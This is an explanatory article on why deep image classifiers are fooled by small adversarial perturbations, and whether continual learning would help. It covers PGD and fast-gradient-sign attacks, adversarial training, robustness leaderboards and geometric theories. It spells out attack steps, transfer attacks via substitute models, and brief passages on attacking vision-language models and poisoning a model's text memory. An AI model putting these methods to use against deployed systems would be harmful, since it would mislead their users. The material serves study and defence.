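# Why deep networks are brittle to small input perturbations, and whether continual learning would make them more robust

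## What adversarial examples are and what it means for a model to keep learning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a picture of a tabby cat that an image classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a perturbation that people can hardly see, the same classifier labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in late 2013, a few months after Battista Biggio's group published similar attacks. By Carlini's count, researchers wrote more than nine thousand papers on the subject over the next ten years.

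Researchers still disagree about the cause of this brittleness. Some point out that a deployed model is usually frozen (no longer trained), so an input that fools it once will fool it again. They argue that a model that kept learning would not repeat the mistake. Others reply that updating a model does not remove the source of the weakness, and lets attackers influence what the model learns. The dispute draws on two fields with different vocabularies, adversarial robustness and continual learning (training that goes on through a sequence of tasks or a stream of data, including after deployment).

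### How an attack works

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into a score for each possible label. The parameters $\theta$, or weights, are the numbers that training sets. A loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make it small. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

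$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, with one number for every pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. This formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack instead raises the score of a wrong label that the attacker chooses. For example, an intruder may need a face-recognition system to identify them as a particular employee so that it opens a door.

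The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of how big a change is. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance across all the pixel values, $L_0$ is the number of values changed, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Most work on images uses $L_\infty$. With a budget of 8/255, every colour value in the image can change by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255, all at the same time.

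In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow explains the choice of the $L_\infty$ norm. Paying people to label every attacked image would be slow and expensive, so researchers assume that any image within $\varepsilon$ of a labelled one keeps its label. They need a norm under which that assumption is safe. In his example from a set of handwritten digits, a 4 with random noise added is 4.8 from the clean image in $L_2$, while a real 9 is only 2.83 away. An $L_2$ budget large enough to include the noisy 4 would therefore also include a different digit. In $L_\infty$, the noisy 4 is 0.3 away and the nearest image of another digit is 0.76 away, so a budget between those distances includes the noisy 4 and excludes the other digits.

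Goodfellow prefers a wider definition, under which any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake counts, however large the change. His example is a picture he took on his phone of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He calls the small-perturbation version a "toy game" that is clear and very hard for the defender to win, but does not model real security problems. Most experiments on adversarial examples still use the small-perturbation version.

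In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, although Goodfellow complains that researchers use the term for several different levels of access. Black-box attacks often work because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model tends to fool others trained for the same task. The attacker can therefore train a substitute model, build adversarial examples against it, and send them to the target. This is more likely to work if the attacker trains the substitute to mimic the target's answers to queries, or attacks several substitutes together. In a 2016 experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, researchers built images against four networks at a time, and a fifth network classified at most 6% of them correctly.

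The order of moves also matters. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and, according to Goodfellow, usually wins. If the defender moves first, the attacker can design an attack against that specific defence (an adaptive attack). This makes defending extremely difficult, and Goodfellow gives it as the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues introduced. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a small study of how such attacks unfold, describes a typical version:

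1. Add random noise to the clean image, staying inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. Move every value a small fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
3. Pull back any value that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from the original, and keep all values within the valid range of brightness. This is the projection.
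4. Repeat for a set number of steps, restart from other random points, and keep the worst result for the model.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $t$ for the step number:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big)$$

Durgule used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget long, and three random starts. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step. Both need only the tools used to train the model. As Carlini says in his talk, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Training follows the gradient with respect to the weights, while an attack follows the gradient with respect to the input.

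### Training on attacks, and where robustness stands in 2026

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples generated against it. Madry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the loss averaged over the training data. For each batch of images, the procedure runs PGD against the current weights, updates the weights to classify the perturbed images correctly, and then attacks the new weights. This takes a lot of computation, since a 20-step attack needs twenty gradient computations before each update. Many variants also train on clean images, and Durgule weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally.

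Researchers judge the result by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget. It is therefore an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it. (A few networks come with a mathematical proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a certain share of inputs, which gives a lower bound, but the proofs have so far gone with poor clean accuracy.)

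Weak attacks have repeatedly misled researchers. A defence may disrupt the gradient that PGD follows while leaving misclassified inputs just as close to the original, a failure known as gradient masking. Carlini demonstrates the problem of weak attacks on a defence from a leading computer-security conference, where the network had 92% clean accuracy. Under the attack in the designers' own code, accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested. When he reversed the sign of the attack's objective, a one-character change, accuracy fell to 5%.

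To make such errors rarer, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks that needs no tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, now relies on AutoAttack but also records lower scores found by more specialised attacks. One entry's score drops from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when the evaluators add attacks transferred from a related model.

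The table compares the best results with those of undefended networks on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). The CIFAR-10 rows come from RobustBench as of April 2026. The ImageNet rows come from a copy of RobustBench's table, from about August 2025, on the software directory Ecosyste.ms.

| Data and $L_\infty$ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
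|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best entry of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best entry overall, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | No defence | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best entry | 78.62% | 59.68% |

An ordinary network gets nothing right under attack, and the best defended ones still lose about a fifth of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a quarter on ImageNet. Progress has also slowed. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 22 points between the 2018 and 2020 leaderboard entries and by about 8 in the next four years, and nothing on the April 2026 leaderboard beats the 2024 record. The network that set that record was trained on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 real training images.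 Carlini was already saying that progress had plateaued about four years after AutoAttack appeared in 2020. Researchers still rely on networks of this generation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) takes 17 of its ImageNet classifiers from the February 2025 leaderboard.

The networks at the top of the table seem to lose little clean accuracy, but the loss is hard to measure because they are larger than the undefended networks and train on more data. Goodfellow suggests weighting accuracy on clean and attacked inputs by how often one expects each. By that measure, the best CIFAR-10 entry outperforms the undefended network once attacks make up about 1.5% of inputs.

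All these figures are for classifiers that pick from a fixed list of labels. The leaderboard doesn't include vision-language models, which take an image together with text and answer in text, so we can't use it to tell whether the most recent ones are still vulnerable to small perturbations. There is reason to expect that they are, because the image enters the model as a large array of continuous numbers, and anyone who has the weights can follow the gradient with respect to those numbers, with a chosen sentence as the target. Text is harder to attack because words are discrete, so an attacker can't change them by arbitrarily small amounts. Carlini thinks this might make language models easier to defend, but if a model also accepts images, the attacker again has a continuous input to work with. Models with private weights are harder to attack, since the attacker has to rely on transfer or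 on many queries.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues limit the leaderboard to defences that give usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. They found that defences which break these rules often just make attacks harder to compute. The rules appear to exclude any model that adjusts itself to each input, so the figures in the table describe frozen networks rather than ones that keep learning.

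### Four ways a deployed model can change

Ordinary accuracy figures rest on the assumption that test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. Goodfellow points out that a real attacker can violate both conditions, by choosing unusual inputs and by searching for a single mistake and then sending that same input every time. This correlated attack keeps working indefinitely against a frozen model. People who propose learning after deployment as a remedy may mean any of four different things.

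The most common way for a model to keep learning is periodic retraining. The developer gathers new data for weeks or months, trains a new version (from scratch or starting from the old weights), tests it, and replaces the old version. The model's weights don't change between releases, but the developer has time to inspect the data and reject a new version that performs worse.

Online weight updates change the model while it is in service, after every example or small batch, with feedback from its use as the training signal. For example, a spam filter can learn each time somebody clicks "not spam". It can respond to a new spamming trick within minutes if someone labels the messages correctly.

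In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts some of its parameters using the unlabelled inputs it is about to classify. Because it has no labels to learn from, it trains on a substitute objective, such as making its predictions more confident. Some versions discard the change after each input, and others carry it forward. The usual purpose is to cope with fog, blur or a new camera, though researchers have also proposed it as a defence against adversarial attacks.

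Many language-model products keep a text memory. Software saves notes or past conversations and adds them to the model's next input, also called its context. The model's behaviour changes because the input has changed, and it changes back when someone deletes the notes. The weights stay fixed, so $f_\theta$ is still the function the developer released, though users may well describe this as the system learning from them.

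Updating a network's weights on new data risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. Suppose a network learns to tell the digits 0 to 4 apart and then trains only on 5 to 9. Both tasks use the same weights, and the new loss does not penalise errors on the old digits, so gradient descent overwrites what the network needed to recognise them. Accuracy on 0 to 4 can collapse after a short period of training. The simplest countermeasure is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new data but requires extra storage and computing time.

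### Evasion and poisoning

The attacks described so far are all evasion attacks, in which the attacker fools a trained model by changing its input and leaves the model itself unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. The model may then show that behaviour on inputs nobody has tampered with, or only on inputs that carry a mark the attacker has chosen. Goodfellow separates the two by where they enter the pipeline, with poisoning acting on the training data that produce the parameters $\theta$ and evasion acting on the test inputs that those parameters turn into outputs.

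An attacker who can only send queries to a frozen model may fool it but cannot change its weights $\theta$. If a model trains on what its users send, the same input can both fool it and shift its weights, affecting its later behavior. How much influence this gives an attacker depends on how the model is updated. Periodic retraining gives the developer a chance to review inputs before they affect the weights, while online updates and test-time adaptation generally do not. A text memory leaves the weights unchanged, but an attacker who gets a false or malicious note into it can affect every later conversation that draws on that note.

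## The view that high-dimensional geometry causes the weakness

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, is a list of 150,528 numbers. Some researchers think that this large number of dimensions explains most of the weakness. Tiny changes to many of the numbers can add up to a large change in the model's output, and nearly every point in such a space may lie close to a region that the model gets wrong. If these researchers are right, continually updating a model would make little difference to its robustness, since it would still have to classify inputs from the same space.

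### From rare pockets to a linear response

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. For every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1, these changes averaged 0.058 per pixel and reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1, almost twice as large, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 produced an error rate of only 5%.

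"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggested that the errors lie in "pockets" that have extremely low probability but are dense in the input space, as the rational numbers are among the reals. A number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. In the same way, a test image would almost never fall in a pocket but would always be close to one.

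*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) raises the objection that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange decision rule. Szegedy's group had also found that errors carry over between networks. They trained two networks on separate halves of the digits, built adversarial examples against one and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The other network misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. If each network had its own scattered tiny pockets, those pockets should rarely overlap.

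Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause, that networks respond to their inputs in too linear a way. Consider a classifier that multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker who may change every input by at most $\varepsilon$ shifts the total by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$, so

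$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w^\top \delta \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. The budget per pixel stays the same as $n$ grows, but the shift grows in proportion to $n$.

For the photograph, $n$ is 150,528. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker changes each value by 1/255, a single level of brightness, choosing each sign to lower the total. The total then falls by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9. If the total is the log-odds of "cat", this takes the classifier from 95% confidence to 5%. If a coin toss decides each sign instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the total typically moves by $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, about 0.015. The chosen perturbation has $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of the random one, or about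 388 times, although both change every pixel value by the same amount.

Equal weights are the attacker's best case. In general the ratio is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, which falls towards 1 if a few pixels carry nearly all the weight. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that natural images line up with the weights much less well than a chosen perturbation does. The ordinary score is itself a sum over $n$ inputs, so if cat photographs agreed with the weights at most pixels, their scores would also grow with $n$, and extra pixels would give the attacker no advantage.

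To extend the argument to deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss by its linear approximation around the image:

$$L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \;\approx\; L(f_\theta(x), y) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

The gradient now takes the place of the weights, so the best perturbation within the budget is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y))$. This is the fast gradient sign method. It is exact for a linear two-class model, but it should work for a deep network only to the extent that the network is nearly linear.

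One reason to expect this is that most modern networks are made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Designers chose them because nearly linear networks are easy to train. In the experiments, a single step was enough. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (a deep design built from linear pieces) misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. As Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image further along the gradient-sign direction, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong label held over a long continuous stretch, whereas it would have appeared and disappeared repeatedly if the errors lay in small pockets.

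The linear account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so they are sensitive to perturbations in similar directions. When a plain linear classifier and the maxout network both got an attacked digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial-basis-function network, which gives confident predictions only near stored templates, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. One perturbation can also work on many images, so an update that corrects a single attacked image helps only if it changes the model's response over a broad region.

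*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and is exactly linear within each, so one can compute where a straight line crosses from one region to the next. The original image and its adversarial counterpart lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation, but it rules out only the strict version, in which the whole step stays inside one linear region. The attack needs only a gradient that stays roughly the same along the step, which is possible across hundreds of borders if each one changes the gradient slightly. Curvature does matter for some networks. Those trained only against the one-step attack soon proved vulnerable to multi-step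 attacks, which should not happen if the loss were close to linear everywhere.

### Concentration of measure and the two spheres

Another argument rests on an effect called concentration of measure and assumes nothing about how the network responds. A hemisphere covers 50% of the surface of a globe of radius 1, and extending it by a band 0.1 wide beyond the equator raises its share to 55%. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the same band raises the share above 99%, because almost all of the surface lies close to the equator. By the isoperimetric inequality, any set that covers half the sphere grows at least as much as a hemisphere does when extended by the same distance.

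Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, asked whether this could explain adversarial examples, and built a task simple enough to analyse. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere it is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. They ran a gradient attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so its correct label could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same attack found no errors when the inputs had fewer than 100 dimensions.

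They also proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. Let $p$ be the accuracy on the inner sphere, at least one half but below 1, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Then, up to a constant,

$$d(E) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean with a share $p$ of a bell curve below it. It grows very slowly as $p$ approaches 1. In 500 dimensions, if a classifier is right 99% of the time, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10, however the errors are arranged. Doubling this limit requires cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000. Gilmer's group trained sixty networks of three quite different designs, and all came close to the limit.

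The bound applies both to a frozen classifier and to one that has just learned from its latest mistake. On this task, an update helps against small perturbations only by lowering the overall error rate, which has to fall very far before the classifier becomes robust.

Under the theorem, a classifier can avoid adversarial examples only by making no errors. Gilmer's group achieved this with a small network whose units square their inputs, which suits a task about distances from the centre. After 50 million training points, it separated the spheres perfectly. After a million, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but its decision boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes, and the attack found adversarial examples. The group also started the network at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps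 they could find adversarial examples. This happened because the network could lower its average loss by becoming more confident on typical points at the expense of rare ones.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust classifier for the same spheres, built from a graph that links nearby data points. So a robust classifier is possible for this task, and the difficulty is getting standard networks to learn one.

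### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Images do not lie on spheres. With pixel values between 0 and 1 they lie in a cube, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result there. Take any classifier that assigns a label to every point of the cube, and any class that it assigns to at most half of the cube. Draw a random image from that class. With probability at least

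$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

either the classifier already gets the image wrong, or an adversarial example exists within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$. The number $U$ is the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if images of the class are spread evenly over the whole cube, and it grows as they crowd into a smaller part.

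The theorem's relevance to photographs depends on $U$. Shafahi and colleagues use a budget of $\varepsilon = 10$ in their pictures of attacked photographs, and for that budget the formula gives a positive probability as long as $U$ is below roughly $10^{274}$. Densities can be so large in high dimensions that even this limit is easy to exceed. If the images of a class filled a smaller cube evenly, with every pixel value varying independently, the sides of that cube in 150,528 dimensions would have to be at least 99.6% as long as those of the full one for $U$ to stay under the limit. Such images would look like television static. Real photographs are far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels nearly always have similar colours.

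The theorem is weaker still for the $L_\infty$ norm that most experiments use. The budgets of interest in that norm are below 1, where the formula is uninformative unless $U$ is small. Shafahi and colleagues show that some sets in the cube grow about as slowly as the formula allows, so this limitation is not a flaw in their proof.

Shafahi and colleagues' own experiments also count against dimension as the direct cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks trained on the large digits were much easier to fool than networks trained on the originals. Yet the researchers prove that enlarging the digits does not reduce the best achievable robustness. If every classifier for the small digits is vulnerable at some Euclidean distance, then every classifier for digits twice as wide is vulnerable at twice that distance, and the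 image vectors are also twice as long. This is the case in which the signal grows along with the number of inputs. The extra fragility therefore came from how the networks were trained. With adversarial training instead, the distance needed to fool the networks doubled with each doubling of the width, as the theorem predicts.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 inputs with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes, but networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the complexity of the photographs, which vary in many more ways than digits do and so have a lower $U$. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

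### Networks with random weights

A third group of theorems concerns the network and assumes almost nothing about the data. These theorems start from a linear function with random weights $w$. When the input dimension $n$ is high, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given input $x$, so the score $w^\top x$ is typically only about $\|w\|\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$. The nearest point where the score changes sign is at distance $|w^\top x|/\|w\|$, or about $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$. For the photograph, that is 1/388 of its length as a vector, or 0.26%.

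Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the same distance is enough, up to logarithmic factors, for most ReLU networks of fixed depth with weights drawn independently from a bell curve and each layer much narrower than the one before. Following the gradient is enough to find the perturbation. Their work grew out of *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019), which gives a geometric argument about attacks that change only a few input values. That argument doesn't limit how much each value changes, so the result may not be a valid image.

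Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, replaced the shrinking layers with a much milder condition, that no layer be exponentially wider than another. For a network with $\ell$ hidden layers and a fixed input, a single gradient step changes the sign of the output with probability at least $1-q$, and the length of the step satisfies

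$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2} \;\le\; C^{\ell}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/q)}{n}}$$

for some constant $C$. The proof scales the input to length $\sqrt{n}$ and shows that the output there is at most a constant, that the gradient is at least a constant, and that the gradient hardly changes within a large ball around the input. Walking a constant distance against the gradient must then carry the output past zero, and a constant distance is tiny beside $\sqrt{n}$. This is the linear explanation again, this time with a proof that the network is linear enough.

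Depth weakens the result because the factor $C^\ell$ grows exponentially with the number of layers. Bartlett and colleagues also show that a sufficiently deep random network computes almost the same output for every input, so it has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu remove the condition on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022).

All of these theorems cover fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Most image classifiers have been convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended the theory to convolutional networks with a concentration argument about rotations. The input at each position is a short vector with one number per channel. If the first layer is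 random, applying the same rotation to all these vectors does not change the network's statistics, and in high dimensions nearly every rotation is close to one that flips the output. The proof shows that a perturbation exists, but not how to find it. The perturbation's size is at most about $1/\sqrt{c}$ of the input's length, where $c$ is the number of channels. A colour photograph has three channels, so the guaranteed perturbation is of the same order as the image itself.

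In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) brought the distance back down to about $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in the input. One gradient step is enough, with probability at least 95%. They assume a fixed depth, a smooth activation function (which excludes ReLU but not its smooth variants), a minimum number of channels that grows with the logarithm of the number of positions, and layers that don't widen too quickly. Three-channel photographs probably fail the condition on channels, but the result closes most of the gap between the two kinds of network.

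### Trained networks and natural images

The theorems show that a typical network with random weights is fragile before training begins. Such a network has not learned anything, so changing the sign of its output is not a classification error. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour behind this fragility. Daniely and Schacham offer a little evidence that the fragility survives training. They trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, and scaled the images to a length of 28, so that $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$ equals 1. Most images had an adversarial example within a few units, about the distance that the theory gives for random weights. Proofs also exist for trained networks, but those that Daniely cites cover only networks with two layers.

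The theorems about spheres and cubes have the opposite weakness, since they cover trained networks but require data that fills the space. To check how far MNIST is from that condition, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. A standard convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry therefore allows a network of about that accuracy to have errors five times as far away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

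Shafahi and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to data on a low-dimensional surface within the cube, because $U$ is infinite there. They reply that adding a little random noise to every image thickens the surface enough for the theorem to cover the noisy images. This is correct, but a thin layer of noise still leaves $U$ far above the limit worked out earlier for small budgets. They also consider letting the classifier answer "don't know" over most of the cube. The theorem would not apply to such a classifier, but an attacker could still make it useless by pushing ordinary images into the "don't know" region.

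The success of adversarial training is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the geometric view, because it has made CIFAR-10 networks far more robust without removing any input dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues accept that such gains, which came without any fall in the ordinary error rate, show that real datasets are not at the limit they proved for spheres. Goodfellow and colleagues expect the gains because a network with a hidden layer can keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels, which a linear classifier cannot do. Standard training does not require this. When they trained their maxout network on fast-gradient-sign examples, its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, which is consistent with random noise being nearly perpendicular to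 the directions that most affect the output.

That defence weakens the original claim. If some weights in the same space are much more robust than others, high dimension explains why a small perturbation can be enough to fool a network, but whether it is enough depends on training. The directions a trained network responds to also depend on its data, which may contain non-robust features (patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse). Daniely and Schacham themselves think the interesting cases are those where a robust classifier exists, since people recognise the same images without being fooled.

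The geometric view could still be right about how much robustness is possible. As the budget grows, adversarially trained MNIST networks go abruptly from resisting nearly every attack to resisting almost none. Shafahi and colleagues expect this behavior from a classifier near its fundamental limit. They suspect the limit is much lower for complex photographs. But nobody knows the value of $U$ for real photographs, so we can't tell how close the CIFAR-10 record is to that limit.

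## The view that the training data and its features cause it

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary networks are easy to fool because they rely on non-robust features in their training data. A person recognises a dog by its ears and tail. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use those too, along with any faint pixel pattern that tends to occur in pictures of dogs, because both kinds of feature reduce its loss. If this is right, a model that keeps training for accuracy on similar data will keep relying on the same fragile patterns.

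### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. How furry an animal looks could be one. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0$$

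It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

On unperturbed inputs, a useful, non-robust feature clearly agrees with the label on average. Under attack, that average agreement turns negative, so the attacker can make the feature evidence for the wrong class. Ordinary training gives weight to every useful feature, robust or not. Under adversarial training, relying on a non-robust feature raises the loss, so the network learns not to use it.

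Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already built an artificial dataset with this property in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $n$ weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, each feature points to the right class only about 51% of the time, but their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so it is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to $-0.03y$, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 does not flip its sign.

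Tsipras's group proved that on this dataset no classifier can have both high accuracy and high robustness. If a classifier's error rate on clean examples is $r$, and the attacker's budget is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\; r$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean examples has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate on them has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy on clean examples and 95% robust accuracy.

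The strong feature is misleading in 5% of examples, and a classifier that is right 99% of the time must predict against it in at least four in five of these. An attacker can shift the weak features of examples whose strong feature is correct by $2\eta$, which gives them exactly the same distribution as the misleading examples of the other class. The classifier then predicts against the strong feature just as often, and is wrong when it does.

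The theorem covers every possible classifier, including one built with perfect knowledge of the distribution, so collecting more data does not remove the trade-off. It is less clear whether the same trade-off exists for photographs. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, mostly on MNIST, and reduced it when they used the whole dataset. But they designed their artificial dataset so that no classifier could be both very accurate and robust, and people seem to classify photographs both accurately and robustly. Ilyas and colleagues describe another dataset that has a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier. Ordinary training doesn't find that classifier because it also puts weight on a fragile feature that isn't needed.

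### Filtering a dataset

If non-robust features cause the weakness, then removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody has a list of these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter:

1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. For each training image, record the activations of its last hidden layer, which are the features that the network's final linear step uses.
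2. Pick a second training image at random and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activations as the first.
3. Give the adjusted image the first image's label.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

Because the second image is random, any feature that the robust network ignores should have no systematic connection with the new label. A control experiment used the same procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

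| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, filtered through the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, filtered through the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

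These attacks are weaker than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. An $L_2$ budget of 0.5 allows an average change of about 2.3 brightness levels per colour value, compared with 8 on the leaderboard.

The network trained on the robustly filtered images resisted nearly half of the weaker attacks, even though its training included no attacks. Its accuracy held up under attacks of up to 2,500 steps, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the same team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) point out that gradient descent or a particular network design can't be the entire cause of adversarial examples, because the same design and training method produced a partly robust network once the images changed.

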